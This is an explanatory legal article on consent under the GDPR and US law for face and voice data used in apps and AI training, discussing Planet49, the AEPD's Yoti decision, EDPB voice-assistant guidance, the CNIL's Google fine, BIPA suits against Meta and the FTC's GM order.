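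The sponsors' box shows that an opt-in can contain a default. A link beside it opened a list of 57 companies, each with an "Unsubscribe" link. If an entrant did not go through the list, Planet49 chose up to 30 sponsors at its own discretion. The CJEU was not asked about this arrangement. An entrant who ticked the box plainly agreed to some advertising, but Planet49 could not tell from the tick which companies the entrant had accepted.

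Regulators and lawyers have applied the judgment's reasoning to other interfaces. *EDPB publishes updated guidelines on consent under the GDPR* (2020), from the law-firm bulletin Global Compliance News, treats a slider set to "on" as equivalent to a ticked box. *EDPB Adopts Updated Consent Guidance* (2020), from another law-firm bulletin, WSGR Data Advisor, reports that consent is also invalid when its wording is accepted as part of a general privacy policy. This rules out the common argument that the user agreed to the setting by agreeing to the terms.

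### Data protection by default

Planet49 concerns only companies that rely on consent, but Article 25(2) of the GDPR applies whatever the legal basis. It requires controllers to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty covers how much data they collect, what they do with the data, how long they keep it and who can see it. In particular, a person's data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless that person intervenes.

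If the photo app has a public gallery, new avatars have to stay out of it until the user adds them. A default that keeps all deleted selfies for five years would also be hard to defend, because few purposes require keeping them that long.

Article 25(2) is less clear about training. A company could argue that improving its models is one of its purposes and that uploads are necessary for it, so a default that sends uploads to training complies. The opposing reading is that someone who opened the app to store pictures has asked for storage, and training is an additional purpose that the company has switched on for itself. This reading fits the idea of a default better, but the article does not settle which purposes may be active at the start, which depends on the legal basis. If the company relies on consent, training has to start switched off, whereas a company relying on legitimate interest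 has to justify the default by balancing its interests against the user's.

### How Yoti's identity app works

The AEPD's resolution against Yoti is the decision that applies these rules most directly to face data and AI training. The Spanish authority opened its investigation in December 2023 and published the resolution on 10 March 2026. The trade news site PPC Land has a detailed account in English.

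A user of Yoti's Digital ID app uploads a government identity document and takes a selfie to create a verified account they can use to prove their age. Yoti computes a face template and stores it while the account is active. When the user changes their PIN or recovers the account, the app scans their face again and compares it with the template. Yoti is the controller for the app, so it is responsible for the consent. Yoti also sells age checks to other businesses, which are the controllers for those checks.

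On the second screen, the app detects the user's location. In Spain it offers two answers, "I am 14 or over" and "I am 13 or under", and only the first allows the user to continue. Children in Spain can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 14. The AEPD found that the app did not verify the answer.

The authority found three infringements and fined Yoti €950,000 in total.

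| Finding | GDPR article | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Processing face templates without a valid exception to the ban on special category data | 9 | €500,000 |
| Invalid consent to research and development | 7 | €200,000 |
| Keeping data for longer than their purposes required | 5(1)(e) | €250,000 |

The AEPD imposed the largest fine because it rejected the argument about authentication. It called it "particular negligence" that Yoti had repeatedly told users the face pattern served to guarantee their identification, while denying that the company processed special category data.

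The AEPD judged how long Yoti could keep data by when each purpose for it ended. Yoti checks at sign-up that a live person is in front of the camera, and that purpose ends when the check is done. Yoti kept the biometric template anyway, for the life of the account or for three years after the last activity, for use in a later PIN change or account recovery. The AEPD found this disproportionate because the user might never need either. Biometric Update points out that the authority did not explain how an app could recover an account by face without storing anything to compare the face with. The rest of the finding is easier to accept. Yoti kept location data derived from IP addresses for five years, although it needed them only to determine which country's age limit applied. It could also keep images of fraudulent documents for up to two years to train its fraud-detection software, which is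 a different purpose from checking the identity of the person who submitted them.

### The research setting

The consent finding concerned a pre-ticked box in the app's settings. While the box stayed ticked, Yoti could use the person's data to train and improve its age-estimation algorithms. Yoti wrote in its documentation that "the default value is that data can be used for R&D".

An identity app is an unusually good source of training data for an age model, which is trained on photographs labelled with the person's age when each was taken. Yoti's research data included timestamped face images and the month and year of birth from the identity document, so the age could be calculated from the two dates. The company had trained its model across 12 age bands, four gender groupings and three skin-tone groups, or 144 combinations.

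Besides faces and birth dates, the research data covered gender, document type, country, video and audio recordings, device information, the user's behaviour in the app and health-related information. Yoti estimated race and ethnic origin from skin tone to check the model for bias. Health data and data revealing ethnic origin are special category data whether or not anyone uses them to identify a person. Yoti explicitly included app users aged 13 to 18. In Spain, where the minimum age was 14, a 14-year-old who created an account and did nothing more was enrolled in the research.

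Yoti replied that it had taken steps to make the default clear and that users could opt out in the settings. A similar argument had persuaded the German appeal court in the lottery case, but Yoti's position was weaker in one respect, because its opt-out was in the settings, while Planet49's ticked box was on the page that every entrant had to fill in. Verifile's *How a candidate can opt out of Yoti's data research*, an undated help page from a company that vets job candidates, gives the route as "More", then "My Data & Permissions", then "Our Internal Research". A user could finish signing up without visiting that screen. The AEPD also noted, according to Biometric Update, that users could accept the privacy policy without opening it.

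The AEPD answered that the option to opt out later did not repair the missing consent. In its view "there should not be a subsequent revocation at the data subject's request", because the company should have obtained proper consent in the first place. The order also matters in practice, because withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. If a default counted as consent, Yoti could lawfully have used every picture it collected until the user found the menu and opted out, or for the entire life of the account if the user never did.

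A serious argument for Yoti's default is that an opt-out brings in more people, and probably a more varied group, than asking for volunteers, who are rarely typical of everyone. An age model trained on too few faces from some group will estimate that group's ages less accurately, and a young adult mistaken for a child may lose access to a service. These benefits may make the research worthwhile, but they don't show that a particular 15-year-old agreed to take part. A company that finds them compelling can recruit volunteers, pay them or try to justify the research on another legal ground. Yoti had collected pictures of children aged 6 to 12 through an online portal that required an adult's consent. It also gathered some through schools in South Africa, a method that the ICO advised against because of its data protection implications.

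In setting the €200,000 fine, the AEPD took into account that the research served Yoti's commercial interests, that the data were on servers outside the EU and that minors were involved. The fine was the smallest of the three. According to Biometric Update, the consent complaint was the easiest to fix, with minor changes to the design and defaults.

### The appeal

Yoti rejected the decision "in the strongest possible terms" and appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's High Court. It told Biometric Update that it had cooperated with the AEPD's requests for information but had never been notified that it was under investigation. In April 2026 the AEPD confirmed that the fine was suspended during the appeal (Lauwereys and Brandstätter, 2026, *Digital wallet Yoti sees Spanish GDPR fine temporarily suspended*). Yoti also does not yet have to carry out the AEPD's orders to change the app, because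 its six months to comply start when the resolution becomes final.

There was still no timetable for a hearing by September, according to PPC Land's *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (2026). By then, Yoti had publicly accepted that a stored face template is special category data. The remaining public dispute was mostly about whether the app must offer access without a face scan, and Yoti removed the app from the Spanish app stores because of it.

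The consent finding is the most secure of the three because it rests on Planet49, whose interpretation of EU law the Spanish court has to follow. To overturn it, Yoti would probably have to show that the box did not work as the AEPD described, or that the company had another legal basis for the research. The retention finding depends on judgments about proportion that a court could make differently, and the Article 9 finding raises the unresolved question of alternatives to the scan.

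### A preselected switch that the user must click past

Yoti's users could miss the setting. A company could remove that objection by putting the switch, on by default, on a set-up screen above a "Continue" button. Every user would then see the switch and perform an act by pressing the button.

In Planet49 the entrants also pressed a button with the preset tick in view, but this did not help the company. Szpunar had argued that taking part in an online activity and consenting to the use of data cannot be the same act, and that consent must not look secondary to what the user came for. Users press "Continue" to get to the app. Some will have read the line about training and some will not, and the company cannot tell which.

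The result changes if the button's label names the processing. If the screen replaces the switch with two buttons, "Train on my photos" and "Don't train on my photos", pressing the first is an act directed only at training. This takes the same number of taps, and a person who reads only the buttons still learns what they are agreeing to.

### A prominent notice and thirty days to object

The strongest case for treating silence as agreement is a well-run opt-out. The photo app emails every user and shows a banner for 30 days, saying that it will train on uploads from a stated date unless the user objects, which takes one tap. This is much closer to the committee example than a hidden menu is, because the question is in plain view, the company has explained how it will interpret silence, and users have time to answer.

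If a company emails users that a setting will be switched on unless they object within 30 days, their silence is still inactivity under Recital 32. The company might argue that users acted by continuing to use the app after the notice. But the EDPB's rule against treating scrolling as consent also covers "similar activity", according to the law firm Manatt's *EDPB Updates Guidelines on Consent Under the GDPR*, and people open a photo app simply to look at their photos. The problem is clearest with dormant accounts. A user who has not opened the app for a year may not see the email, yet the company counts them as consenting on day 31.

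If the banner merely announces the change, adding an "OK" button does not establish consent, because pressing it shows only that the user has seen the announcement.

The company may still be able to carry out part of its plan. For ordinary photographs, it can try to rely on legitimate interest, which requires notice and a right to object, among other things, but does not require treating users' silence as consent. Article 9 rules this out for face grouping. American law is also divided. The Illinois biometric statute requires a written release before a company collects a scan of face geometry, so 30 days of silence would not be enough there either. California's privacy statute instead gives consumers a right to limit how businesses use sensitive data, including biometric data, which leaves it to the consumer to act first.

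### A choice with no preselection

An app satisfies the first premise if it shows "Yes" and "No" with neither selected and requires the user to pick one before continuing, because pressing either button is an affirmative act.

Requiring users to choose, with no option preselected, has drawbacks. Under Recital 32, an electronic request should not be "unnecessarily disruptive" to the service, and people faced with eight such screens at set-up would learn to press whatever is nearest. Making a choice also doesn't guarantee that the answer reflects what the person wants. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' replication, the wording of the question made a large difference to the answers even when there was no default. A forced choice supplies the act that a preset lacks, but consent separately requires that the person understood the question and could refuse without penalty.

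For face grouping, the words on the screen also have to meet Article 9's stricter standard. Answering "Yes" to "Keep your memories organised?" would not meet it, because the user has not expressly agreed to the creation of a face template.

### A setting switched on by an administrator

In the ICO's example of a meeting assistant that recognises speakers' voices, the software enrols the staff. In many workplaces an administrator would enrol them with one switch for the whole organisation. Using that switch is an affirmative act, but Article 4(11) refers to an indication of the data subject's own wishes. Neither an IT manager nor the software company can therefore consent to a voice template on an employee's behalf.

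The closest judgment is the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-61/19* (2020), which concerned the telephone company Orange România. Its customers signed contracts stating that they had agreed to Orange keeping a copy of their identity document. Sales staff ticked the box beside this clause before the customer signed. Orange said that staff first explained this aloud and ticked the box only if the customer agreed. Customers who refused had to confirm their refusal in handwriting on a separate form.

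The CJEU held that Orange's contract could not demonstrate valid consent. Orange had to prove that the customer had agreed to the particular clause, and neither a tick by its own staff nor a signature at the end of the contract proved this. The contract also could not demonstrate consent if its wording misled customers into thinking that they had to agree to the clause to get the contract. The judges also objected to the extra form required for refusing, which made it harder to refuse than to accept.

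If Orange's evidence of consent was insufficient, an employer's is weaker still, because Orange's customers were present and, according to the company, had been asked. When an administrator turns on the setting, employees may first learn about their voice templates from a transcript with their names in it, and guests from outside the organisation may not learn of them at all.

An administrator can still properly use the switch to decide whether the organisation offers the feature, leaving each person to decide whether to enrol their own voice. Verifile describes a similar arrangement for Yoti's research, in which Yoti may use data only if the partner organisation gives permission and the individual explicitly consents. That seems inconsistent with the rest of the page, which explains to candidates how to opt out, because people who had explicitly consented would be withdrawing their consent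 instead. Anyone who has to opt out of something they never agreed to has not consented.

### Starting positions compared

A face feature can start switched off without much difficulty. The payments company Revolut lets customers pay by face, and its *Terms & Policies* describe the feature as voluntary. Customers have to enrol before it works. They can freeze the feature, which keeps the template for later, or withdraw consent, which immediately deletes the template. After withdrawing consent, they would have to enrol again to use the feature.

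| Setting | Position at the start | What the person did | Is there an act of consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet49, contact by sponsors | Off | Ticked the box | Yes, though the CJEU did not rule on its validity |
| Planet49, tracking cookies | On | Left the tick and entered the lottery | No |
| Orange România, copies of identity documents | Ticked by sales staff | Signed the contract | Not shown by the tick or the signature |
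| Yoti, research and development | On | Nothing | No, according to the AEPD (under appeal) |
| Revolut, paying by face | Off | Enrolled | Yes |

Revolut asks customers who enrol to consent to face matching. For diagnostics and troubleshooting, which include research and analytics on how customers use the feature, it relies on legitimate interests, a legal ground that does not require consent.

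## One agreement for several purposes

Revolut asks its customers about a single use of their faces, but many products ask one question about several uses. Companies commonly do this in two ways. They can put several purposes behind one button, so that a user of the photo app who taps "Agree" accepts face grouping, avatars and training together. They can also put the consent inside their terms of service, where the user accepts it in the same tap as the rules on refunds and copyright.

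A product can bundle consent in two ways, and either can occur without the other. A clear screen that is only about data still bundles consent if its single button covers three purposes that a user might want to decide on separately. A clause about a single purpose also bundles consent if it is in paragraph 14 of a contract.

Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, regulators presume that consent is not free if people cannot agree separately to different uses of their data "despite it being appropriate in the individual case". This requirement is called granularity. The EDPB's consent guidelines give the example of a retailer that asks customers, in one request, to let it send them marketing emails and share their details with other companies in its group. Because the request combines two purposes, the consent is invalid for both.

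Under Article 7(2), if a written declaration also concerns other matters, the request for consent must be clearly distinguishable from them and in plain language. On paper, the EDPB accepts a passage that clearly stands out or a separate sheet. On a screen, the request cannot be a paragraph within the terms and conditions, and the action that accepts the contract cannot also serve as consent, so putting the clause in bold is not enough if users accept everything with one tap.

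A company can ask for consent to each purpose separately and still fail on conditionality, the question of whether it may turn away people who refuse one of the requests.

### A voice assistant, purpose by purpose

Voice assistants are a good test of granular consent because one recording can serve several purposes. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) identify four common ones: carrying out the user's request, improving the machine-learning model, recognising the speaker, and profiling the user for personalised content or advertising. At the time, more than 3 billion smartphones had a voice assistant, usually switched on by default.

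The data the assistant needs depends on how it handles a request. On standby, the device keeps a few seconds of sound in a buffer and checks it for the wake word, without sending any audio elsewhere. If the device detects a match, it streams what the user says next to the provider, whose servers often check the wake word a second time. Software transcribes the speech and identifies the requested action ("turn on") and its details ("the kitchen light"). If an outside company's app handles the command, the provider sends the action and details to that company. The assistant then answers or acts, and returns to standby.

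A voice assistant can turn on a light without the provider knowing who is speaking, keeping the recording afterwards or working out what the speaker might buy. But reading out someone's emails requires access to their account, and in a shared kitchen the assistant should have some way to tell whose emails to read.

Applying the granularity test to such a product takes four steps.

1. List the purposes, describing each one closely enough that a user could accept it and refuse the others.
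2. Remove any purpose that does not depend on consent.
3. For those that remain, check whether each could go ahead without the others.
4. Give every purpose that could its own opt-in, with its own information about the data involved.

Under EU law, a voice assistant does not need consent to carry out a user's request. The ePrivacy rules, which protect users' devices alongside the GDPR, require consent before a company stores information on a device or reads information from it, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) applies that exception to carrying out requests, but not to the assistant's other functions. Under the GDPR, too, consent is the wrong legal basis for processing that is necessary for a contract. Asking users to consent to voice processing to answer their requests would offer them a choice they don't have,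 because the assistant cannot work without processing speech.

At the third step, the other three purposes are easy to separate. An assistant can recognise a speaker without adding the recording to a training set. It can learn from recordings without building an advertising profile, and a company can show personalised advertising without a voice template.

| Purpose | Does it need consent? | What the user should be able to decide |
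|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a request | No, if strictly necessary for it | Whether to make the request |
| Improving the model | Yes | Whether the company may reuse recordings |
| Recognising the speaker | Yes, and it must be explicit | Whether the company may create a voice template |
| Profiling for content or advertising | Yes | Whether requests may feed a profile |

Three independent yes-or-no decisions allow eight combinations of answers, but a single button allows only two, which affects both the company and its users. Suppose that 60 of every 100 users want the assistant to recognise their voice, and that 15 of those 60 would also let the company train on their recordings. With separate switches, the company gets voice templates from 60 people and training data from 15. If it bundles the two and all 60 accept, it gets training data from 60 people, 45 of whom would have refused if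 asked separately. Some of those 45 may instead turn down the bundle and lose a feature they wanted.

A voice template used to identify a speaker is special category data, so further conditions apply. Mondaq's *European Data Protection Board Issues Draft Guidance on Virtual Voice Assistants*, which covers the consultation draft, reports that users must have an equivalent option that doesn't involve a voice template, and that the template should be stored on the user's device, not on a remote server.

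Other people's voices are harder to handle. A speaker in a living room also picks up guests and children, but the person who set it up can consent only for their own data. The EDPB recommends filtering out other voices and background noise where possible. If a provider discovers an accidental recording, for example while staff are reviewing recordings for quality, it must check that it has a legal basis for each purpose and otherwise delete the recording. If the assistant recorded someone because it misheard its wake-up expression, the owner's consent to training is therefore not enough to put that recording in the training set.

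The EDPB also objects to user accounts that bundle an assistant with services such as email or video streaming. Its objection is about transparency, since a shared account comes with a long and complex privacy policy that users can't reasonably follow. But such an account also makes granular consent harder, because each added service has its own purposes.

### Where one purpose ends and another begins

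Granularity applies to purposes, and the EDPB allows one consent to cover different operations that serve the same purpose. Recognising a speaker takes several operations, from enrolment to comparison, but the user needs to consent to them only once.

A company could merge several purposes by giving them one broad name. "Improving our services" could cover training a speech model, having staff listen to recordings and developing an unrelated product, all under one switch. The EDPB's 2026 summary deals with granularity and vagueness together. Its longer consent guidelines list "improving user experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" as names that are usually too vague unless the company adds detail. Without a rule against vague names, granularity would be easy to avoid, because a company could always describe several purposes as one.

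The board's own list for voice assistants can be criticized on similar grounds. Its section on improving the model covers both training the machine-learning system and having people review recordings and transcripts. Many users might accept that software learns from their voice but object to a stranger listening to what they said at home. The same criticism applies to Yoti's research setting, where one ticked box covered every kind of data the company used.

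Companies can fairly reply that any purpose can be divided without end, and few people would want to decide separately about training in March and training in April. The words "appropriate in the individual case" in Recital 43 set some limit on how finely consent must be divided, though not a precise one. A sensible approach is to ask separately about uses where people are likely to answer differently, for instance because different people will see the data, the data will leave the company, or the company can't easily undo the use later. Under that approach, companies should ask separately about human review but not about each round of training.

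### Google's two boxes

The best-known penalty for bundled consent is the €50 million fine that the French regulator, the CNIL, imposed on Google on 21 January 2019. It was the largest fine under the GDPR at the time. Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, had complained in the days after the law began to apply. The CNIL examined what happened when someone set up an Android phone and created a Google account.

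To create a Google account, the user had to tick "I agree to Google's Terms of Service" and a second box agreeing to the processing of their information as described on the screen and in the privacy policy. The CNIL found that ticking these boxes meant agreeing at once to all the processing Google based on consent, including personalised advertising and speech recognition. Under the GDPR, consent is specific only if the person gives it separately for each purpose.

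Google had provided separate settings, but users had to press "More options" to reach them, and the setting for personalised advertising was already ticked. The CNIL objected to both. Users could end up with personalised advertising without having chosen it, whether or not they opened the menu.

The regulator also found that the information was too scattered for users to give informed consent. Google spread it over several documents, and users sometimes needed five or six actions to reach the relevant part. The section on personalised advertising did not make clear how many services were involved, including Search, YouTube, Maps and the Google Home speaker. In June 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the fine.

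The case concerned advertising, and the CNIL did not decide whether Google processed biometric data. The CNIL's reasoning applies more strongly to voice templates, which need consent that is explicit as well as separate. Ticking a box that refers to a privacy policy falls short of an express statement about one's voice.

### Whether more questions help

One objection to asking for separate consent for each purpose is that people already face too many consent requests. The EDPB accepts that this causes "click fatigue", in which people who see such requests every day stop reading them. If so, splitting one agreement into four may only lead people to agree four times without reading instead of once.

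Machuletz and Böhme (2020), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, studied consent to several purposes using cookie dialogs. They assigned 150 university students in two countries to one of three versions. The control group could accept or refuse three purposes separately. A second group saw only one purpose. A third saw three purposes and a highlighted button that selected them all.

Whether students saw one purpose or three made no significant difference to their decisions or to how they perceived the dialog. Students who saw the highlighted button accepted more purposes than the control group and were worse at recalling what they had accepted. When the researchers reminded them of their choice, they regretted it more often, and they found the dialog more deceptive.

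The result for the number of purposes is weak evidence against fatigue. With about 50 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 28 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. Three choices on one screen are also a much lighter burden than a new request on every website. The result for the button is more useful to a company designing a consent screen, because the button bundled the purposes again after the dialog had separated them. Students could still choose each purpose individually, but many used the button and then misremembered what they had done.

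Companies have several ways to keep separate consent requests clear. One is layering, in which the first screen gives the essentials in a few lines and links to the rest. The EDPB recommends this for small screens in particular. It also suggests testing the wording on panels of customers and revising it until they understand it. Such tests would show a company whether four short questions work better than one long one.

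Another option is to ask at the moment of use. Consent has to come before the processing it covers, but the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect every consent at sign-up. The photo app can ask about face grouping when the user first opens the albums, and a voice assistant can ask about voice recognition when someone in a shared household first says "read my messages". Users then get one question at a time, when they have a reason to care about the answer.

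Asking for consent when a user requests a feature works less well for training. Users ask for albums and messages, but they never ask for a better model, so there is no natural moment to ask. The company has to choose one, and it has a strong incentive to pick a time when people are in a hurry. Layered notices are also difficult on assistants without a screen, because users can't skim a spoken notice as they can a page. The EDPB still requires companies to inform these users, and recommends building voice interfaces that can do so.

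Consent fatigue is a good reason to ask for less. A company that needs consent for eight uses of someone's voice has to explain all eight, and putting them behind one button only hides how many there are. The company can shorten the list without taking any decision away from the user by dropping uses that few people would choose and not requesting consent for those the service needs anyway.

### Agreement through terms in the United States

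A company that relies on its terms of service for consent to process voices would probably lose a legal challenge in Europe but may win one in the United States. The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR, and people who object to how a company uses their data often sue under wiretapping or hacking laws. Whether a company broke those laws generally depends on whether it had permission, which a contract can give.

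Consent through terms of service decided a September 2026 case about voice templates, which American law calls voiceprints. Nicholas Robinson, who lives in California, claimed that Meta broke an anti-hacking law by collecting his voiceprint when he made a call on its Messenger app. According to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026), Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 15 September that Robinson had consented to the alleged collection by accepting Meta's terms of service. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that Robinson made the agreement when he signed up for an account.

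American courts can find consent in conduct that doesn't count as consent under the GDPR. In April 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed a suit by people who claimed that food bank websites they had visited passed their data to Meta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Data Privacy Class Lawsuit Over Food Bank Sites* (2026), she held that people agree to Meta's privacy policy by continuing to use Facebook and Instagram, and that the policy covered the alleged conduct. She dismissed the suit even though she accepted that the plaintiffs might not have agreed to share medical and financial data. Under the EDPB's view, a company can't infer consent merely because someone continues to use a website.

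Both cases ended before trial. Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026), a commentary by lawyers on the food bank case, advises companies to raise such defences early, because arguments based on privacy policies can still succeed on a motion to dismiss. At that stage the court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a company can win without showing that anyone read the policy.

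A reasonable argument for the American approach is that people accept contracts every day without reading them, and commerce would slow down if each clause needed its own signature. Courts can refuse to enforce the worst clauses, so buyers have some protection even if they read nothing. This argument is harder to apply to voiceprints. A user who accepts a refund policy can at least find out what it means when they ask for a refund, but a user whose voice a company has turned into a template may never notice anything that would prompt them to look at the terms.

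### The Illinois written release

Under section 15(b) of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must obtain a written release before it collects someone's biometric data. It must also first tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose, and how long it will keep and use the data. The act covers voiceprints, fingerprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. It excludes photographs but covers the face measurements that companies extract from them.

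The act requires a release specifically about biometric data, which is closer to the GDPR's explicit consent than anything in the two California cases. However, it has no rule like Recital 43. A company has to name its purpose, but section 15(b) does not require a separate release for each one, so a single signature might cover voice recognition and training if the notice described both.

The act matters mostly because individuals can sue under it without proving they lost anything. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a law firm's note for employers, explains that the $1,000 figure is for negligent violations and the $5,000 figure for intentional or reckless ones. Facebook paid $650 million to settle the Illinois claims over Tag Suggestions. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), a newer suit against the company, also lists a $68.5 million settlement over Instagram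 and the $1.4 billion that Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas under that state's biometric law.

For a time the potential damages were far larger. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that a company breaks the act every time it scans someone without a release. On that reading, a voice feature that recognised 1,000 people once a day for a year could in theory have cost its maker $365 million at the lower rate. The state legislature amended the act in August 2024 so that a person can recover damages at most once for repeated collection by the same method. The same feature would now cost its maker $1 million. The amendment also confirmed that an electronic signature can serve as a release.

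The law firm DLA Piper reports that on 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Illinois applied the amendment retroactively, which reduced older claims too. The limit depends on the person, the company and the method of collection, not the number of purposes. A company that uses one voiceprint for three purposes without a release would probably owe each person for one violation, so the damages give it little reason to ask for consent to each purpose separately.

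### Two suits over the same app

Illinois law produced a different outcome for Messenger. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois resident, sued Meta in August 2023. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company collected voiceprints from Facebook and Messenger users without the consent that section 15(b) requires. The case went to the same California court that later dismissed Robinson's.

Delgado had also accepted Meta's terms, which contained a clause choosing California law. If the clause held, she could not rely on the Illinois act. Under California's rules, a court can disregard such a clause if it conflicts with a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disregarded the clause in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), following a 2016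 ruling against Facebook in the Tag Suggestions litigation.

Meta argued that the situation had changed since 2016 because California had passed a consumer privacy act. Judge Susan Illston disagreed. The California act protects only California residents and lets individuals sue only after a security breach, so applying it would have left Delgado with no equivalent claim. In February 2026, Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge in Illinois, also refused to enforce the clause in another suit about Messenger, according to Bloomberg Law's *Facebook Messenger Biometric Privacy Suit Will Stay in Illinois* (2026).

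Meta's other defence was that it had recorded Delgado's voice but never made a voiceprint, a word the Illinois act does not define. In June 2026 Illston declined to end the case on that ground. Barnes & Thornburg report her view that it does not matter whether Meta used the data to identify Delgado, because "BIPA applies if it could". Delgado had presented evidence that Meta could link recordings to people through their accounts and through systems that estimate probable matches. Illston also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment. She did not say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

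This test depends on what a company can do, whereas Article 9 of the GDPR depends on its purpose. A company that holds voice data and account names but doesn't plan to match them might escape Article 9 and still need a release in Illinois. The test also makes compliance harder to plan, since a company can gain new abilities without deciding to use them on voices.

Nobody has yet proved that Meta made voiceprints. The June ruling found a factual dispute over whether the company's systems could identify people by voice (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta loses bid to end Illinois voiceprint suit over Facebook, Messenger audio*). In July Illston refused to let Meta appeal immediately (MLex, 2026, *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints*). That case was continuing when Breyer dismissed Robinson's suit in September (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data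 use authorized*).

Robinson and Delgado made similar accusations about the same app, and both had accepted Meta's terms. Robinson lost because the law he relied on allowed consent through a contract. Delgado's claim rests on a statute that requires notice and a release specifically for biometric data, and a general agreement to terms does not clearly meet either requirement. A Californian with Delgado's complaint has no such statute to rely on.

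### GM, OnStar and a single accept button

The FTC has also brought granularity into American law, through an order it finalised on 14 January 2026 against the carmaker General Motors (GM) and its connected-car service OnStar. The data came from cars and was not biometric, but the consent screen had the same fault as the voice assistant's single button.

Crooks and Hintze report in *FTC Finalizes Order Against GM and OnStar Over Driver Data* that the FTC alleged GM combined safety and maintenance alerts with enrolment in Smart Driver, a feature unrelated to maintenance. Customers could only accept or decline both together, and the wording did not make clear which alerts they would lose by declining. GM and OnStar then sold data on precise location, hard braking, seat-belt use and speeds over 80 mph to companies including consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for lenders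 and insurers. Some drivers lost their insurance or paid more for it.

The bundle worked because most drivers want safety alerts, and few would turn them down to avoid a feature they had barely heard of. A photo app that used one button to get consent for both face unlock and model training would benefit in the same way from users' wish to protect their accounts.

The order requires GM and OnStar to obtain affirmative express consent before collecting or disclosing driver data, and separate consent for each unrelated service or feature. They may not degrade a product to punish people who refuse or withdraw consent. These terms resemble the EDPB's, but the order separates consent by service or feature, while the GDPR separates it by purpose. The difference matters for voice and face products because a single feature can serve several purposes, as when a voice assistant answers a question and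 keeps the recording for training. Under the order's wording, a company could argue that training belongs to the feature the customer accepted.

The order also binds only GM and OnStar, and most of its terms last 20 years. The FTC reached it by settlement, so no court tested the legal theory behind it. Crooks and Hintze still advise other companies to stop bundling consent for unrelated services. The FTC had already required express consent for face recognition in its 2021 case against the photo app Everalbum, a case that also concerned training on users' pictures.

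## Making a face or voice scan a condition of use

A company can ask for consent to a face scan on a separate screen, state the purpose and preselect neither answer, but the user may still have no real choice if refusing ends the sign-up. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, regulators and courts judging whether consent is free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to processing that the service does not need. Recital 43 adds a presumption that such consent is not free, and the EDPB leaves it to the company to show otherwise.

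The rule allows some conditions and forbids others. Applying it to a face or voice scan takes four questions:

1. What service did the person ask for?
2. Can the company deliver that service without the scan?
3. If it can, does it offer a real way to get the service without one?
4. What does refusing cost?

A company that cannot deliver its service without the scan, such as a maker of prescription ski goggles, may require one. Consent can still be freely given, because nobody has to buy the service. A company that could do without the scan needs to offer an alternative, and whether people can really refuse depends on how difficult or expensive that alternative is to choose.

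Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the service. A face scan is necessary by definition for a "face-entry gym" but not for a gym. If companies could choose the description, they could make any scan count as necessary by including it in the product's name.

### How strictly the Court of Justice reads "necessary"

The leading judgment is *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), by the CJEU's Grand Chamber. Germany's competition authority had barred Facebook from combining its users' accounts with data about what they did on other websites and apps, unless they consented. Meta argued, among other things, that it needed the data to perform its contract, because it had promised users a personalised service.

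The court held that processing is necessary for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable" to a purpose integral to what the company owes the customer. The company must show that it could not achieve the main subject matter of the contract without the processing, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Processing does not qualify just because the contract mentions it or because it is useful. The judges doubted that personalised content met this test, since Meta could offer a social network without it.

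They also require that users be able to refuse unnecessary processing, one operation at a time, without giving up the service. The company must offer those who refuse an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". A gym that preferred face entry could cite those words to charge for an entry card, but a fee high enough to push members back to the scan would be hard to call appropriate.

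In *Mousse* (2025), the CJEU applied the same test to a much smaller item of data, a customer's title. The French railway's ticket site, SNCF Connect, made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame", and an association called Mousse complained. The court held that addressing customers by title is not essential to carrying them by train, because the company could use a neutral greeting. SNCF also pointed to night trains with compartments reserved for women, but the court held that this could not justify collecting a title from every customer, including those who travel by day.

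The night-train point is more useful for biometrics. A bank may have good reason to check a customer's voice before a large and unusual transfer, but that would not make a voice template necessary for everyone who phones to ask for a balance.

Both judgments interpret the contract basis in Article 6. Article 7(4) uses the same idea of what is necessary to perform a contract, and the EDPB reads it strictly there too. Neither case involved biometric data or decided how much security counts as part of the service, and most disputes about face scans depend on that second question.

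### Gyms that let members in by face or finger

In 2023 Facua, a Spanish consumer association, complained that the gym chain Supera, which had 30 centres in 21 towns, had made face recognition the only way into its buildings. Members who refused the scan could not get in, although a card would have opened the turnstile. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, fined the owner, Sidecu, a total of €160,000, made up of fines of €80,000, €50,000 and €30,000. The newspaper El Cronista reported that the AEPD cut the total by 40% to €96,000 because Sidecu admitted the infringements and paid voluntarily.

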